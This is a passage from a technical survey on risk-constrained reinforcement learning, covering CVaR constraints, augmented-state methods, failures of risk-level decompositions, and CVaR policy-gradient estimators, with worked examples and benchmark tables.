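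That fallback matters for problems like the choice between A and B. If p is the only adjustable number and CVaR is the risk, every change that raises return also raises risk, so the direction that improves return is exactly opposite to the one that reduces risk. CCPO has no risk budget, so it would lower p until only A remained, with a return of 8, although a budget of 25 allows 8.316. Its longer-term guarantee is closer to minimising risk first than to trading it against return. Under an extra condition on the gradients, CCPO brings risk within a chosen tolerance of the lowest achievable level in finitely many updates, keeps it there, and then finds an approximately stationary point for return and risk.

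### What CCPO measures as risk

CCPO measures risk as the mean over episodes of a discounted sum of danger scores, which is not a coherent risk measure. A state's score is 0 when it breaks no limit and approaches 1 as violations grow. States that follow an earlier violation get less weight in the sum. If the score is 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, the risk is the mean of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps before the first violation. At γ = 0.99, an episode contributes about 0.90 if its first violation comes after ten steps, about 0.37 if it comes after a hundred, and 0 if there is no violation.

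This number never exceeds 1, so it violates translation invariance (adding a fixed cost to every episode cannot always raise it by the same amount) and positive homogeneity (doubling the costs cannot always double it). It is good at detecting danger ahead, such as a state that is safe now but leads inevitably to a crash. But it doesn't measure the size of a disaster well, since all very large violations score close to 1.

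The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, in which the state and action determine the next state. The policy and starting state can be random, but any uncertainty about whether a pedestrian will step into the road has to be part of the starting state. CCPO therefore addresses a different problem from CVaR-constrained optimization, although its projection could in principle use the gradient of a coherent risk measure instead.

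Hao and colleagues first tested CCPO on emergency braking, where a car has to stop before an obstacle without braking more than necessary. From 15 starting combinations of speed and distance, CCPO always stopped in time, and its braking cost averaged 1.05% above the exact optimum. CPO, which limits mean cost, also always stopped in time, but its average gap was 39.44%. Three other constrained methods failed to stop in time from at least one start. In an additional evaluation, CCPO's average gap was 1.42% and its worst was 4.90%. This close match to the optimum is strong evidence that the method works on this problem, which has only two state variables and one action.

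The next experiments used four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Each cell below gives the share of episodes with a violation, then the mean return, averaged over five training runs. PPO-Lag is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, PCRPO is an earlier method that projects gradients, and FRI learns which states are safe.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
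| CCPO | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.5%, 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 46.5%, 19.3 | 48.5%, 25.8 | 3.3%, 21.9 | 17.6%, 3.3 |
| PCRPO | 42.8%, 22.0 | 11.9%, 24.9 | 16.8%, 8.8 | 6.6%, 15.2 |
| FRI | 4.8%, 18.1 | 6.6%, 30.7 | 8.3%, 10.1 | 83.6%, 25.9 |

CCPO combined few violations with high returns on the first three tasks, but gave up some return on RacecarGoal. Part of its lead over CPO and PPO-Lag arises because their budget on mean cost permits some violations, while CCPO is designed to eliminate them. Comparing CCPO with PCRPO is a fairer test of the projection, although these two methods also measure risk differently. The table reports the number of violations but not their severity, so it cannot show which method has the lowest CVaR.

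### Whether pessimism about reward can replace a limit

Instead of limiting cost, a designer might make the objective itself more cautious. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, trained agents to give extra weight to their worst episodes. Their method ranks the episodes in each batch by total reward and multiplies each episode's influence on the next update by a weight that depends on its rank. The weights come from the function

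w(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η),

where u is the fraction of episodes that do no better, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and η here sets the degree of pessimism. At η = 0.5, the worst tenth of episodes receives about 22% of the weight and the best tenth about 4%. For positive η this is a spectral risk measure of the negative return.

Experiments on six tasks in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, compared pessimistic agents with ordinary ones, using five training runs for each. In the experiments without a cost limit, every safety violation reduced the reward by a fixed amount. At η = 0.5, the pessimistic agents earned a higher total reward at a lower cost than PPO and the related algorithm TRPO on five of the six tasks. At η = 0.25, they also did so on the sixth.

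Policies A and B show how pessimism can make a fixed penalty more effective. Suppose each unit of cost reduces the reward by w. The mean total reward is 8 − 10w for A and 10 − 10w for B, so an agent that maximises the mean chooses B however large the penalty is. If the agent instead maximises CVaR at α = 0.1, A still scores 8 − 10w but B scores 10 − 100w, so the agent chooses A when w exceeds 1/45.

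This threshold is the same as the multiplier value at which the Lagrangian switched between the two policies. In this example, a pessimistic objective with a fixed penalty is a Lagrangian whose multiplier the designer has to guess, and it leads to A or B but never to the mixture that uses the whole budget. If the reward includes no penalty, pessimism gives no protection here, because B earns 10 in every episode and is preferable to A under any attitude to risk.

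The experiments of Markowitz and colleagues do not show whether pessimism can replace a cost limit. Cost fell in the pessimistic runs without a limit, but those runs had no target for judging whether it fell far enough. In separate experiments, they combined pessimism with a limit on mean cost, set at half the cost of an agent trained without penalties. A multiplier adjusted the weight on cost during training. On all six tasks, the pessimistic agents earned more reward than the other constrained methods at the same cost. Because every limit was on mean cost, the comparison does not show whether pessimism also reduced the tail of the cost distribution.

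Something other than caution may also explain the gains. If training worked perfectly, an agent that maximises mean reward would earn at least as much on average as any other, so the ordinary agents must have settled on inferior policies. Markowitz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to exploration, because emphasising bad episodes kept the pessimistic agents' actions more varied, which made them less likely to settle on a policy too early. But FOCOPS, one of the constrained methods in the comparison, had even more varied actions and earned less, so variety cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that focusing on bad episodes also directs learning to the situations where the agent most needs to improve.

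The pessimistic agents also needed a lower penalty weight on cost than most other constrained methods to reach the same limit. Raising η further made cost reach its target sooner but eventually reduced reward.

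## Why the best policy must remember the cost so far

Suppose a robot's first step costs 0 or 20 with equal chance. Either way, the robot then reaches the same state, where it can collect a bonus worth 1 at a further cost of 20, or skip it. The CVaR of the total cost at α = 0.5 must be at most 20. If the robot collects the bonus only after a first step that cost nothing, every episode costs 20. This meets the limit, and the mean return is 0.5.

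A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, because the state is the same in both cases. If the robot collects the bonus with probability p, a fraction 0.5p of episodes cost 40, and episodes that cost 20 fill the rest of the worst half. CVaR is then 20 + 20p, which exceeds the limit of 20 unless p is 0, so the robot never collects the bonus and earns nothing. Raising the limit to 22 doesn't close the gap, since the best policy without memory then earns 0.1 and the best policy with memory earns 0.55.

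Memory would not help if the limit applied to the mean cost. The mean is 10 plus 20 times the probability of collecting the bonus, so under a limit of 20 the robot can collect it in any half of the episodes. A policy that tosses a coin to decide whether to collect the bonus also earns 0.5, consistent with Altman's result from the first section. CVaR also depends on which costs occur together in one episode, and a policy can control that only if it remembers the first cost.

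### Adding the unspent reserve to the state

In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed that a policy can minimise CVaR by remembering one extra number instead of the full history. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and the work that followed from it.

The argument starts from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with its reserve t paid in advance. For a fixed t, minimising CVaR means minimising the expected excess, E[(Z − t)₊]. Past costs affect the final excess only through the amount of reserve still unspent, w. At the start w = t, and a step that costs c changes it to

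w′ = (w − c)/γ.

Dividing by γ restates the reserve in the units of the next step, because later costs count for less. The pair (s, w) is the augmented state. Let V(s, w) be the lowest expected excess from that point on. At the end of an episode it is (−w)₊, the amount overspent, and working backwards gives

V(s, w) = min over a of γ E[V(s′, (w − c)/γ)].

The last stage is a search over t for the lowest value of t + V(s₀, t)/α, where s₀ is the starting state.

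The same augmented state works when CVaR is a constraint. With t fixed, the problem is again an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, now on the pairs (s, w), so an optimal policy needs only s and w, and perhaps some randomness. In the bonus example with t = 20, the robot reaches its choice with w = 20 if the first step had no cost and with w = 0 if it was costly. Collecting the bonus causes no excess at w = 20 but an excess of 20 at w = 0, for which the Lagrangian subtracts 20λ/α = 40λ. For any λ above 1/40, the robot therefore collects the bonus only when w = 20.

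### Finding the threshold

As in the previous section, a poor choice of t makes the constraint too strict. In the bonus example with a budget of 20, only t = 20 allows the bonus, because the CVaR of the first step alone already equals the budget. With a budget of 22, any t from 18 to 22 allows the bonus after a first step with zero cost.

*Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that earlier work on CVaR showed only that a best t exists. An obvious way to look for it is to alternate between training the best policy for the current t and setting t to that policy's VaR. The risk never rises from one round to the next, but the search can get stuck. Suppose one policy always costs 50, and another costs 150 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At α = 0.5, their CVaRs are 50 and 60. A search that starts at t = 0 compares their mean costs, 50 and 30, and picks the second policy. That policy's VaR is 0,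 so t never changes. A search that starts at t = 50 finds the safer policy.

Spectral risk measures can need several thresholds. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) describes Bäuerle and Glauner's (2021) two-part solution for them. One part finds a function h that assigns a penalty to each total cost, and the other finds the policy with the lowest expected penalty, E[h(Z)]. For half the mean plus half the CVaR, h consists of two straight lines that meet at t. Other spectral measures give h several kinks or a smooth curve. The state must then include both the cost so far and the current discount, because the discount no longer cancels out.

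Bäuerle and Glauner use global optimisation to find h. Moghimi and Ku instead alternate between computing h from the quantiles of the current policy's return and updating the policy. Their method takes much less computation than a global search, and they prove that it converges for finite sets of states and actions. Because it alternates, however, convergence alone does not rule out the trap in the example above.

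Augmented states make the problem larger. With 1,000 ordinary states and 200 grid values for w, a table has 200,000 entries. A second risk limit needs its own reserve, which raises the number to 40 million. A neural network needs only one more input per limit, but it must be trained on enough episodes at each level of reserve. Many algorithms therefore still train policies that depend only on the current state. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, defend this choice as simple and effective in practice. The bonus example shows that the loss from this choice can be total, but not how large it is in a typical task.

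### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if an agent would abandon it after applying the same criterion again partway through. Suppose the robot reaches the bonus and applies the limit of 20 only to the remaining cost. The bonus costs 20, so the robot is allowed to collect it after either first step. If it always does, half of all episodes cost 40, and the CVaR from the start is 40, twice the limit.

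Nested risk, which Andrzej Ruszczyński developed for Markov decision processes in 2010, avoids this problem when the only aim is to minimise risk. When the agent chooses an action, its past costs are already fixed, so they can be moved outside ρ by translation invariance. By monotonicity, lowering the remaining risk never raises the risk seen from the start. The action with the lowest remaining nested risk is therefore best whatever has happened before. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) also concludes that an optimal policy for nested risk needs only the current state, but adds that nested risk compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step.

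The compounding described in the earlier comparison with static CVaR makes a nested limit hard to interpret. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) also describes static measures as often more intuitive.

The best policy can still need memory when nested risk is a constraint and return is a separate objective. In the bonus example, the policy with memory incurs a cost of 20 in every episode, so its nested CVaR is also 20. A policy without memory has a nested CVaR above 20 if it has any chance of collecting the bonus. Memory therefore adds 0.5 to the return under either kind of limit, because the remaining budget depends on past costs.

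### Choosing the lowest CVaR at every step

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that an agent can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR if, at each state, it takes the action whose remaining cost has the lowest CVaR. The agent computes this CVaR from a learned distribution of future cost.

A small example with α = 0.5 shows why the best policy must remember the cost so far. A driver can take a toll road that always costs 60, or an open road. The open road is clear in 75% of episodes, when it costs 40 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. In the other 25% it is blocked, and the driver must choose between a detour that always costs 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise.

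| Plan | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Toll road | 60 | 60 |
| Open road, detour if blocked | 62 | 58 |
| Open road, gamble if blocked | 42 | 68 |

At the block, the gamble has a CVaR of 120, so the rule picks the detour. With that detour planned, the open road comes to 62 from the start and the toll road to 60, so the rule picks the toll road. Static CVaR favours the open road followed by the gamble, while nested CVaR favours the open road followed by the detour.

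The gamble is best under static CVaR because only a quarter of episodes are blocked, so they all fall within the worst half. Only their mean cost then matters, and the gamble's mean is 60. In the augmented state, the best t is 0, so the driver has no reserve at the block and every further unit of cost counts equally. Moghimi and Ku describe the opposite case, in which an agent that optimises static risk becomes more cautious after favourable events. While the agent still has a reserve, small costs do no harm and only a large overspend matters.

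Once an episode has used up its reserve, a policy that minimises static CVaR therefore has no special aversion to a disaster. A designer who would never accept the gamble at the block needs to add a limit that applies there.

Lim and Malik propose a modified distributional Bellman operator. According to *Beyond CVaR*, their solution covers the special case where some policy that depends only on the ordinary state is optimal for CVaR. The bonus example, with its separate return, falls outside that case.

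### Splitting the risk level between successor states

Another shortcut replaces the reserve with a running risk level. It uses an exact formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy. If the next state is s with probability p(s), then

CVaR_α(Z) = max over q of Σₛ q(s) CVaR_{αq(s)/p(s)}(Z | s),

where q is a reweighted distribution over next states and q(s) is at most p(s)/α. The worst fraction α of episodes takes some share from each next state, and αq(s)/p(s) is the fraction of episodes through s that it includes.

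In 2015, Yinlam Chow and co-authors turned this formula into a planning method by letting the agent choose the best action separately at each state and risk level. The method was attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, while a reserve can take a much wider range of values, and because one table was supposed to give the best policy for every α. Many later algorithms adopted the method.

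Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can fail no matter how finely it divides the risk levels. Their counterexample involves only one decision. If we subtract each of their rewards from 100, it becomes a cost problem with the same detour and gamble as above. Half of all episodes start on a road that always costs 90, and the other half start at the block. As before, α = 0.5.

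Let q be the weight on the block. For the detour, the sum in the formula is 90 + 10q, which is highest at q = 1, so the CVaR is 100. For the gamble, the sum is 90 + 60q up to q = 0.4 and 150 − 90q after that, so the CVaR is 114. The lowest achievable CVaR is therefore 100. The planning method takes the smaller of the two sums at each q before maximising over q, which gives 96 at q = 0.6, a value no policy achieves.

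A real policy fixes its action first, and that action determines which episodes make up the worst half. In the planning method, the action can depend on q, so the method can underestimate the risk but never overestimate it. This is dangerous when enforcing a safety limit. With a budget of 98, the method would indicate that a safe policy exists when none does.

Hau and colleagues prove that a similar split is correct for value at risk (VaR), even when the agent is choosing its policy. To keep the probability of exceeding some cost at or below α, the agent can divide that allowance among the next states and stay within each part. The division and the actions are both chosen to lower VaR, so their order doesn't matter. The split can fail for CVaR because the division is chosen to raise CVaR while the actions are chosen to lower it. Luo and Delage point out that even for VaR, running the policy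 requires tracking the accumulated reward to find the right level at each state.

Entropic value at risk is the highest expected cost over all distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is at most log(1/α). Hau and colleagues found that a published split of this measure gave wrong answers even for a fixed policy. They derived a split that is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, but it also fails when the agent optimises over policies.

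The formula for CVaR still holds for a policy that ignores the risk level. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) explain what goes wrong when a policy uses the level. In their example at α = 0.5, the method assigns a level of 0.5 to a state with three possible actions, and the policy chooses its action based on that level. But given that action, the worst half of episodes all pass through the state, so the correct level is 1, at which the policy would have chosen a different action. No assignment of levels is consistent with the policy's actions, and the reported value is too optimistic.

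They also show that no change to the algorithm can produce a single policy that is best at every α. In the same example, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the state at a running level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. The proof covers deterministic policies, the usual assumption in this line of work.

Methods that track the reserve don't need a separate training run for each risk level, although Godbout and Durand conclude that practitioners should train a separate policy for each one. The table V(s, w) covers every starting reserve, and changing α changes only which starting reserve is best. Muni and colleagues use this property to obtain policies for a range of α from one training run.

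### Charging for excess cost as it occurs

Muni and colleagues set out to fix a practical weakness in Bäuerle and Ott's method, which penalises excess cost only at the end of an episode. A learning algorithm therefore gets no signal during the episode about which steps caused the excess. Problems with no fixed end have no final step at which to apply the penalty, so each update multiplies V by γ and adds nothing. Any bounded initial guess then shrinks to zero, and every action looks equally safe. The correct V grows without limit as w falls, and the original convergence proof requires an initial guess that does the same.

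Their reformulation charges each step for the excess it adds:

(c − w)₊ − (−w)₊.

Suppose the reserve is 20 and three steps cost 15 each, with no discounting. The first step stays within the reserve and adds no penalty. The second brings the total cost to 30, which exceeds the reserve by 10, and all 15 of the third step's cost is excess. The penalties of 0, 10 and 15 sum to 25, the same as the single penalty that Bäuerle and Ott's method applies at the end. The reformulated problem therefore has the same optimal policies.

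Muni and colleagues prove that the new Bellman operator is a contraction with factor γ on all bounded functions, so applying it repeatedly converges from any bounded initial guess. They also show that w can be restricted to a bounded range. For example, once the reserve exceeds the largest possible future cost, increasing it further changes nothing.

To store w in a table, the algorithm rounds it to a grid with spacing Δ. The error in the optimal CVaR is then at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1 this is 990Δ, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires a spacing of about 0.001. If each step costs at most 1, the values of w that matter can range from 0 to 100, and the grid needs about 100,000 values for every ordinary state. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error may be much smaller. When costs are never negative, rounding w down also helps with safety, because the computed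 CVaR is never below the true CVaR of the resulting policy.

The algorithm can also learn from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. Because w changes by a known rule, one observed step can update the estimates for every grid value at once. Muni and colleagues prove convergence if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

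The method was tested on a small simulated terrain where each step normally costs 1 and entering a crater costs 10. With 5,000 grid values, one run per random seed produced policies for α from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and switched to a longer, safer route. The learned policies closely matched those computed from the known probabilities, except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, near where the preferred route changes.

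These tests support the theory in a problem small enough for tabular methods. They do not cover neural networks or problems where the agent maximizes a separate return under a risk budget. For a fixed t, a designer could multiply the same step penalties by λ/α and subtract them from the reward. A constrained agent would then get an immediate signal each time it overspends.

### Distributional dynamic programming

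An algorithm can also store the whole distribution of future cost at each augmented state. Ávila Pires and co-authors developed this approach in 2025 and called it distributional dynamic programming. Muni and colleagues report that it solves a broad class of problems, including static risk. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* calls the underlying process "stock-augmented", where the stock is the running total.

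For static CVaR, the agent can choose the action with the lowest expected excess of the total cost over t, given the cost so far. The failed rule in the toll-road example instead chose the action with the lowest CVaR of the remaining cost. Once t is fixed, the expected excess is an ordinary mean, so the best choice at a later step is also best when judged from the start. Storing the distribution doesn't change which policy is best for CVaR, but it lets the designer find other properties of that policy, such as its mean cost or its probability of exceeding a limit.

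A related distributional equation by Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2026) also handles static risk, but according to Muni and colleagues, it still has the problem of penalties that arrive only at the end.

### A policy that sees a quantile level

In *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) summarize past cost differently. They give the policy an extra input, the quantile level of the accumulated cost, which is a number between 0 and 1. A level of 0.9 means that 90% of visits to the current state have an accumulated cost no higher than that of the present visit.

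To find the level, the algorithm learns the distribution of cost accumulated on the way to each state. It uses the quantile loss from the first section, but with an invertible function. The function turns a level into a cost, and its inverse turns the actual cost so far into a level. The level is bounded, which makes it a convenient input for a neural network, but its meaning shifts during training. A cost of 20 may be unusually high under an early policy and typical under a later one.

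Yang and colleagues first compared the best policies with and without this input in a ten-step toy problem with a cost limit of 15. They found the approximate best returns by enumeration, so differences in training did not affect the comparison.

| α | Best return without memory | Best return with quantile level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 0.5 | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| 0.1 | 9.40 | 13.93 |

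At α = 1, the limit applies to the mean, and remembering the cost so far does not raise the return, as in the bonus example. At α = 0.1, it raises the return by 48%. As expected, a trained policy in another small task chose the more costly action less often as the quantile level rose when α = 0.1, but its choice barely changed when the limit applied to the mean.

The full algorithm, RAC, also converts the limit on total cost into a limit at each state. The conversion relies on the fact that a total can exceed a + b only if the past cost exceeds a or the future cost exceeds b. If each has a probability of at most 5%, the total exceeds a + b with a probability of at most 10%. This bound holds however past and future costs are related, but it can be very conservative. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may lose some return.

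Results on two Safety Gym navigation tasks suggest that the loss can be large. Yang and colleagues compared RAC with WCSAC, an algorithm that limits CVaR without tracking past cost. The table gives the mean of the worst tenth of costs over 100 test episodes and the mean return, for α = 0.1 and a limit of 25.

| Algorithm | PointGoal | CarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | 20.0, −3.7 | 13.0, −28.8 |
| WCSAC | 25.0, 4.1 | 46.2, 5.1 |

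RAC met the limit on both tasks, and also at α = 0.5 and 0.9, but its return was lower than WCSAC's in all six comparisons and negative in five. On CarGoal it left almost half of the budget unused. Remembering past cost is meant to let the policy use the budget where it gains the most return. These results do not show that benefit, but they do not refute it either, because RAC and WCSAC differ in much more than memory. A fairer test would train RAC with and without the quantile level and leave everything else the same.

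## Gradient methods and what has been proved about them

A policy network has far too many weights for anyone to compare all their possible values. Training instead changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that improves the objective fastest, which the gradient gives. Write θ for the weights and P(ω) for the probability that the policy produces a particular episode ω. The gradient of the mean cost with respect to θ is

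∇E[Z] = Σ Z(ω) ∇P(ω) = E[Z ψ], where ψ(ω) = ∇ log P(ω).

The policy affects an episode's probability only through its choice of actions, so the score ψ is the sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over the episode's steps, which the agent can compute without knowing the transition probabilities. Moving the policy parameters slightly along an episode's score makes that episode more likely, so moving them slightly against the average of cost times score makes high-cost episodes less likely.

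A coherent risk measure is the highest expected cost over a risk envelope, which is a set of reweightings of the outcome probabilities. The worst reweighting changes with the policy, so the gradient of the risk measure seems much harder to compute than the gradient of an ordinary expected cost.

### The gradient of a coherent risk measure

Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, found a formula that covers the whole class. Let L be the factor by which a reweighting changes each episode's probability. Then ρ(Z) is the maximum of E[LZ] over the envelope, subject to E[L] = 1. A multiplier ν moves this last condition into the objective:

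E[LZ] − ν(E[L] − 1).

The envelope theorem, a standard result about optimisation, concerns what happens to a maximum when a parameter of the problem changes slightly. To first order, the maximum changes as if the maximiser and the multipliers had stayed where they were. The agent can therefore find the worst reweighting L* for its current policy, hold it fixed, and differentiate only P:

∇ρ(Z) = E[L* (Z − ν) ψ].

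ν is needed because changing P would stop the reweighted probabilities from summing to 1. Any other limit in the envelope that depends on P adds its own term. CVaR's cap of 1/α does not depend on P, so it adds none.

For CVaR, ν is VaR, and L* equals 1/α for every episode that costs more than VaR. Episodes that cost exactly VaR drop out because Z − ν is zero, which leaves

∇CVaR_α(Z) = E[(Z − VaR)₊ ψ]/α.

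In the earlier example, policy A always costs 10, and policy B costs 200 in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest. The only weight here is p, the probability of running B. At p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, VaR is 10. Costs of 200 exceed it by 190 and occur in 2.5% of episodes, and the score of an episode of B is 1/p = 2. The gradient is therefore 0.025 × 190 × 2/0.1 = 95, which matches the formula CVaR = 10 + 95p from the discussion of duality. Without subtracting the VaR, ν, from the costs, the result would be 85.

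Tamar and colleagues write the CVaR gradient as a conditional mean over the episodes above VaR, and say that this also holds for discrete costs. It holds only if the fraction of episodes above VaR is exactly α. Here that fraction is 0.025 and α is 0.1, so the conditional mean, 380, is four times the correct gradient. Its direction is still right, but the CVaR term gets too much weight relative to any other term in the objective.

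Discrete costs also create kinks. At p = 18/19 (about 0.947), the episodes of A exactly fill the rest of the worst tenth. Any number from 0 to 10 is then a valid quantile, and the formula gives a slope of 95 with ν = 10 and 0 with ν = 0. These are CVaR's true slopes on the two sides of the kink, so it has no gradient at that point.

For a measure without a known solution for L*, Tamar and colleagues propose running N episodes, then solving a convex optimisation problem with about N variables to find the worst reweighting of those episodes and its multipliers. They prove that the resulting gradient estimate converges to the true gradient as N grows, under conditions that CVaR, the mean plus semideviation and spectral measures all satisfy.

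A small investment task shows why the choice of risk measure matters even when the gradient is correct. The agent chooses among three assets. The first two have normally distributed returns, with mean 1 for the first and mean 4 and a much wider spread for the second. The third always returns more than 1, has a mean of 3, and occasionally returns an enormous amount. An agent that maximised the mean learned to pick the second asset. An agent that subtracted the semideviation from the mean picked the third, which limits losses. An agent that subtracted the standard deviation instead picked the first, because the rare gains made the third asset's standard deviation infinite. Yet the third asset has a higher return than the first at every quantile. The failure of monotonicity described earlier therefore affects what an agent learns, and more training doesn't remove it.

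### Why most episodes carry no information

In the CVaR formula, an episode whose cost is at most VaR only helps locate VaR. With α = 0.1, this applies to at least nine-tenths of the episodes. The table shows the results for the example at p = 0.5 when the agent estimates the gradient from batches of 20 episodes.

| Episodes in the batch that cost 200 | Probability | Estimated slope of CVaR |
|---|---|---|
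| 0 | 60.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 190 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 380 |
| 3 or more | 1.3% | 0 |

The true slope is 95, and no batch gives an estimate close to it. In most batches the estimate is zero, so the agent moves towards B for its higher return. With three or more bad episodes the estimate is also zero, because the estimated VaR is then 200 and no cost exceeds it. The average estimate is about 87, so small batches also bias the result. The convergence theorem guarantees only that the bias and noise disappear as batches grow.

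Luo and Delage used batches of 20 and describe the same problems. The usual method discards a fraction 1 − α of the data and never learns from episodes that went well, which Greenberg et al. named "blindness to success". If the worst episodes all have the same outcome, the gradient vanishes. This is common early in training, when an agent often fails in the same way.

Their remedy uses the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels up to α. They maximise

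(1 − ω) CVaR_α + ω × (average of VaR_β for β between 0 and α),

where ω is between 0 and 1, and both measures apply to the worst returns. The two terms are equal, so the mixture has the same value as CVaR itself. The second term is useful because VaR has a correct step-by-step decomposition, as Hau and colleagues showed, so the agent can judge individual steps.

The agent learns the quantiles of the future return at each state. For each episode it draws a level β at random between 0 and α, and takes the quantile v at that level as its target. After a reward r, the return still needed is (v − r)/γ, and the new level is the lowest one at which the next state's quantile reaches this amount. In the simplest version of the method, an action earns credit if its outcomes fall short of the current quantile less often than the level implies. Every step then contributes, including those in successful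 episodes. The levels are used only to assign credit, and the policy still depends on the ordinary state alone.

Luo and Delage tested the method in a maze, a lunar lander and a balancing pendulum, with ten training runs each. They added random rewards to one region of each task, so a cautious agent should avoid that region. In the maze, with α = 0.1, the standard CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. An earlier remedy that caps high returns learned to reach the goal, but not always by the safe path. The new method quickly learned to take the safe path. In the lander task, it was the only method that ended with nearly all landings on the safe side.

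These results are good evidence that the remedy finds cautious behaviour where it is easy to identify. Luo and Delage designed their tasks to make it easy to identify, and left out simulated bodies such as Ant because agents could earn high returns by wandering near the start. None of the tasks had a separate cost or a budget. It is also still unknown whether the VaR updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy. If ω falls to zero during training, the last stage is an ordinary CVaR gradient method with the usual convergence properties.

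### Differentiating the cost distribution

A learned cost distribution offers another way to use more of the data. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, a later version of the paper by Xiao and colleagues, derives the gradient of the whole cost distribution. Since probabilities sum to 1, this gradient sums to 0, so any probability added at some costs is removed at others. In the example, the gradient with respect to p is 0.95 at a cost of 0, 0.05 at a cost of 200, and −1 at a cost of 10.

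In a longer task, the theorem adds up such shifts over the states on a sampled path. The shift at state s is

g(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) η(s, a),

where η(s, a) is the distribution of remaining cost after action a. This expression describes how changing the action probabilities at s would change the cost still to come. The algorithm then multiplies the cost values in g(s) by the discount so far and adds the cost already incurred, so that the shift applies to the total.

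On a grid of cost values zᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, the CVaR gradient becomes

∇CVaR_α = (1/α) Σᵢ ∇pᵢ (zᵢ − VaR)₊.

The example gives 0.05 × 190/0.1 = 95 again. But now every batch gives this answer, including the 60% without a bad episode, as long as the learned distribution is correct, because the distribution retains information about B from earlier batches. The same gradient ∇pᵢ also works for other coherent measures, such as the mean plus semideviation.

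A grid introduces an error, and the paper bounds it. To guarantee that the lowest achievable CVaR on the grid is within ε of the true one, it is enough to use

N ≥ (z_max − z_min)²/(α²(1 − γ)ε²) + 1

grid values. With costs from 0 to 200, α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is about 400 million. C51 used 51. The bound covers the worst case, and a much smaller grid may be accurate enough, but the theorem cannot confirm that for a grid anyone would use.

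The convergence theorem concerns the grid version of CVaR. The number of policy updates needed to bring its gradient within ε grows like 1/ε, and each policy update needs a number of distributional Bellman updates that grows only logarithmically with N. The proof allows for the error from stopping the Bellman updates early but assumes that the algorithm knows the transition probabilities.

Another assumption is much more restrictive than it first appears. It requires that, for every policy, the level 1 − α fall strictly inside one of the jumps of the cumulative distribution, with a margin that does not shrink to zero. This excludes kinks like the one at p = 18/19. But the grid probabilities change continuously with θ, so VaR can move from one grid value to another only if training passes through a policy where the cumulative probability equals 1 − α exactly. The assumption rules out every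 such policy, so if θ can vary continuously over its whole range, VaR must be the same grid value for all policies. The paper suggests adjusting α or the grid slightly when the assumption fails, but this only moves the kink to a different policy. Strictly, the theorem covers only the parts of a training run in which VaR stays on one grid value.

The experiments used a 3 × 3 grid with a cliff between the start and the goal. Each step cost 10, and a fall cost 30 and sent the agent back to the start. The short route cost 40 without a fall but crossed a slippery square where the agent fell with probability 0.2, while the safe route always cost 60. If there is no discounting and a fall adds exactly 30, the short route costs 52.5 on average, but the worst tenth of its outcomes average about 115. With α = 1, the trained policy had a highly variable cost. With α = 0.1, it took the safe route. The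 trajectory-based gradient of Tamar and colleagues, used as a baseline, needed far more samples. The theorem assumes known probabilities, so it doesn't directly cover these experiments, which learned the distributions from samples.

The theorem does not cover problems with a budget constraint, so a designer who used the same gradient inside a Lagrangian would need a new proof that accounts for how the policy and the multiplier interact.

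### When a stationary point is far from the best policy

If the policy is a table of action probabilities and visits all the relevant states, mean cost is gradient-dominated, so any stationary point is globally optimal. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* that nested coherent risk is not gradient-dominated in general.

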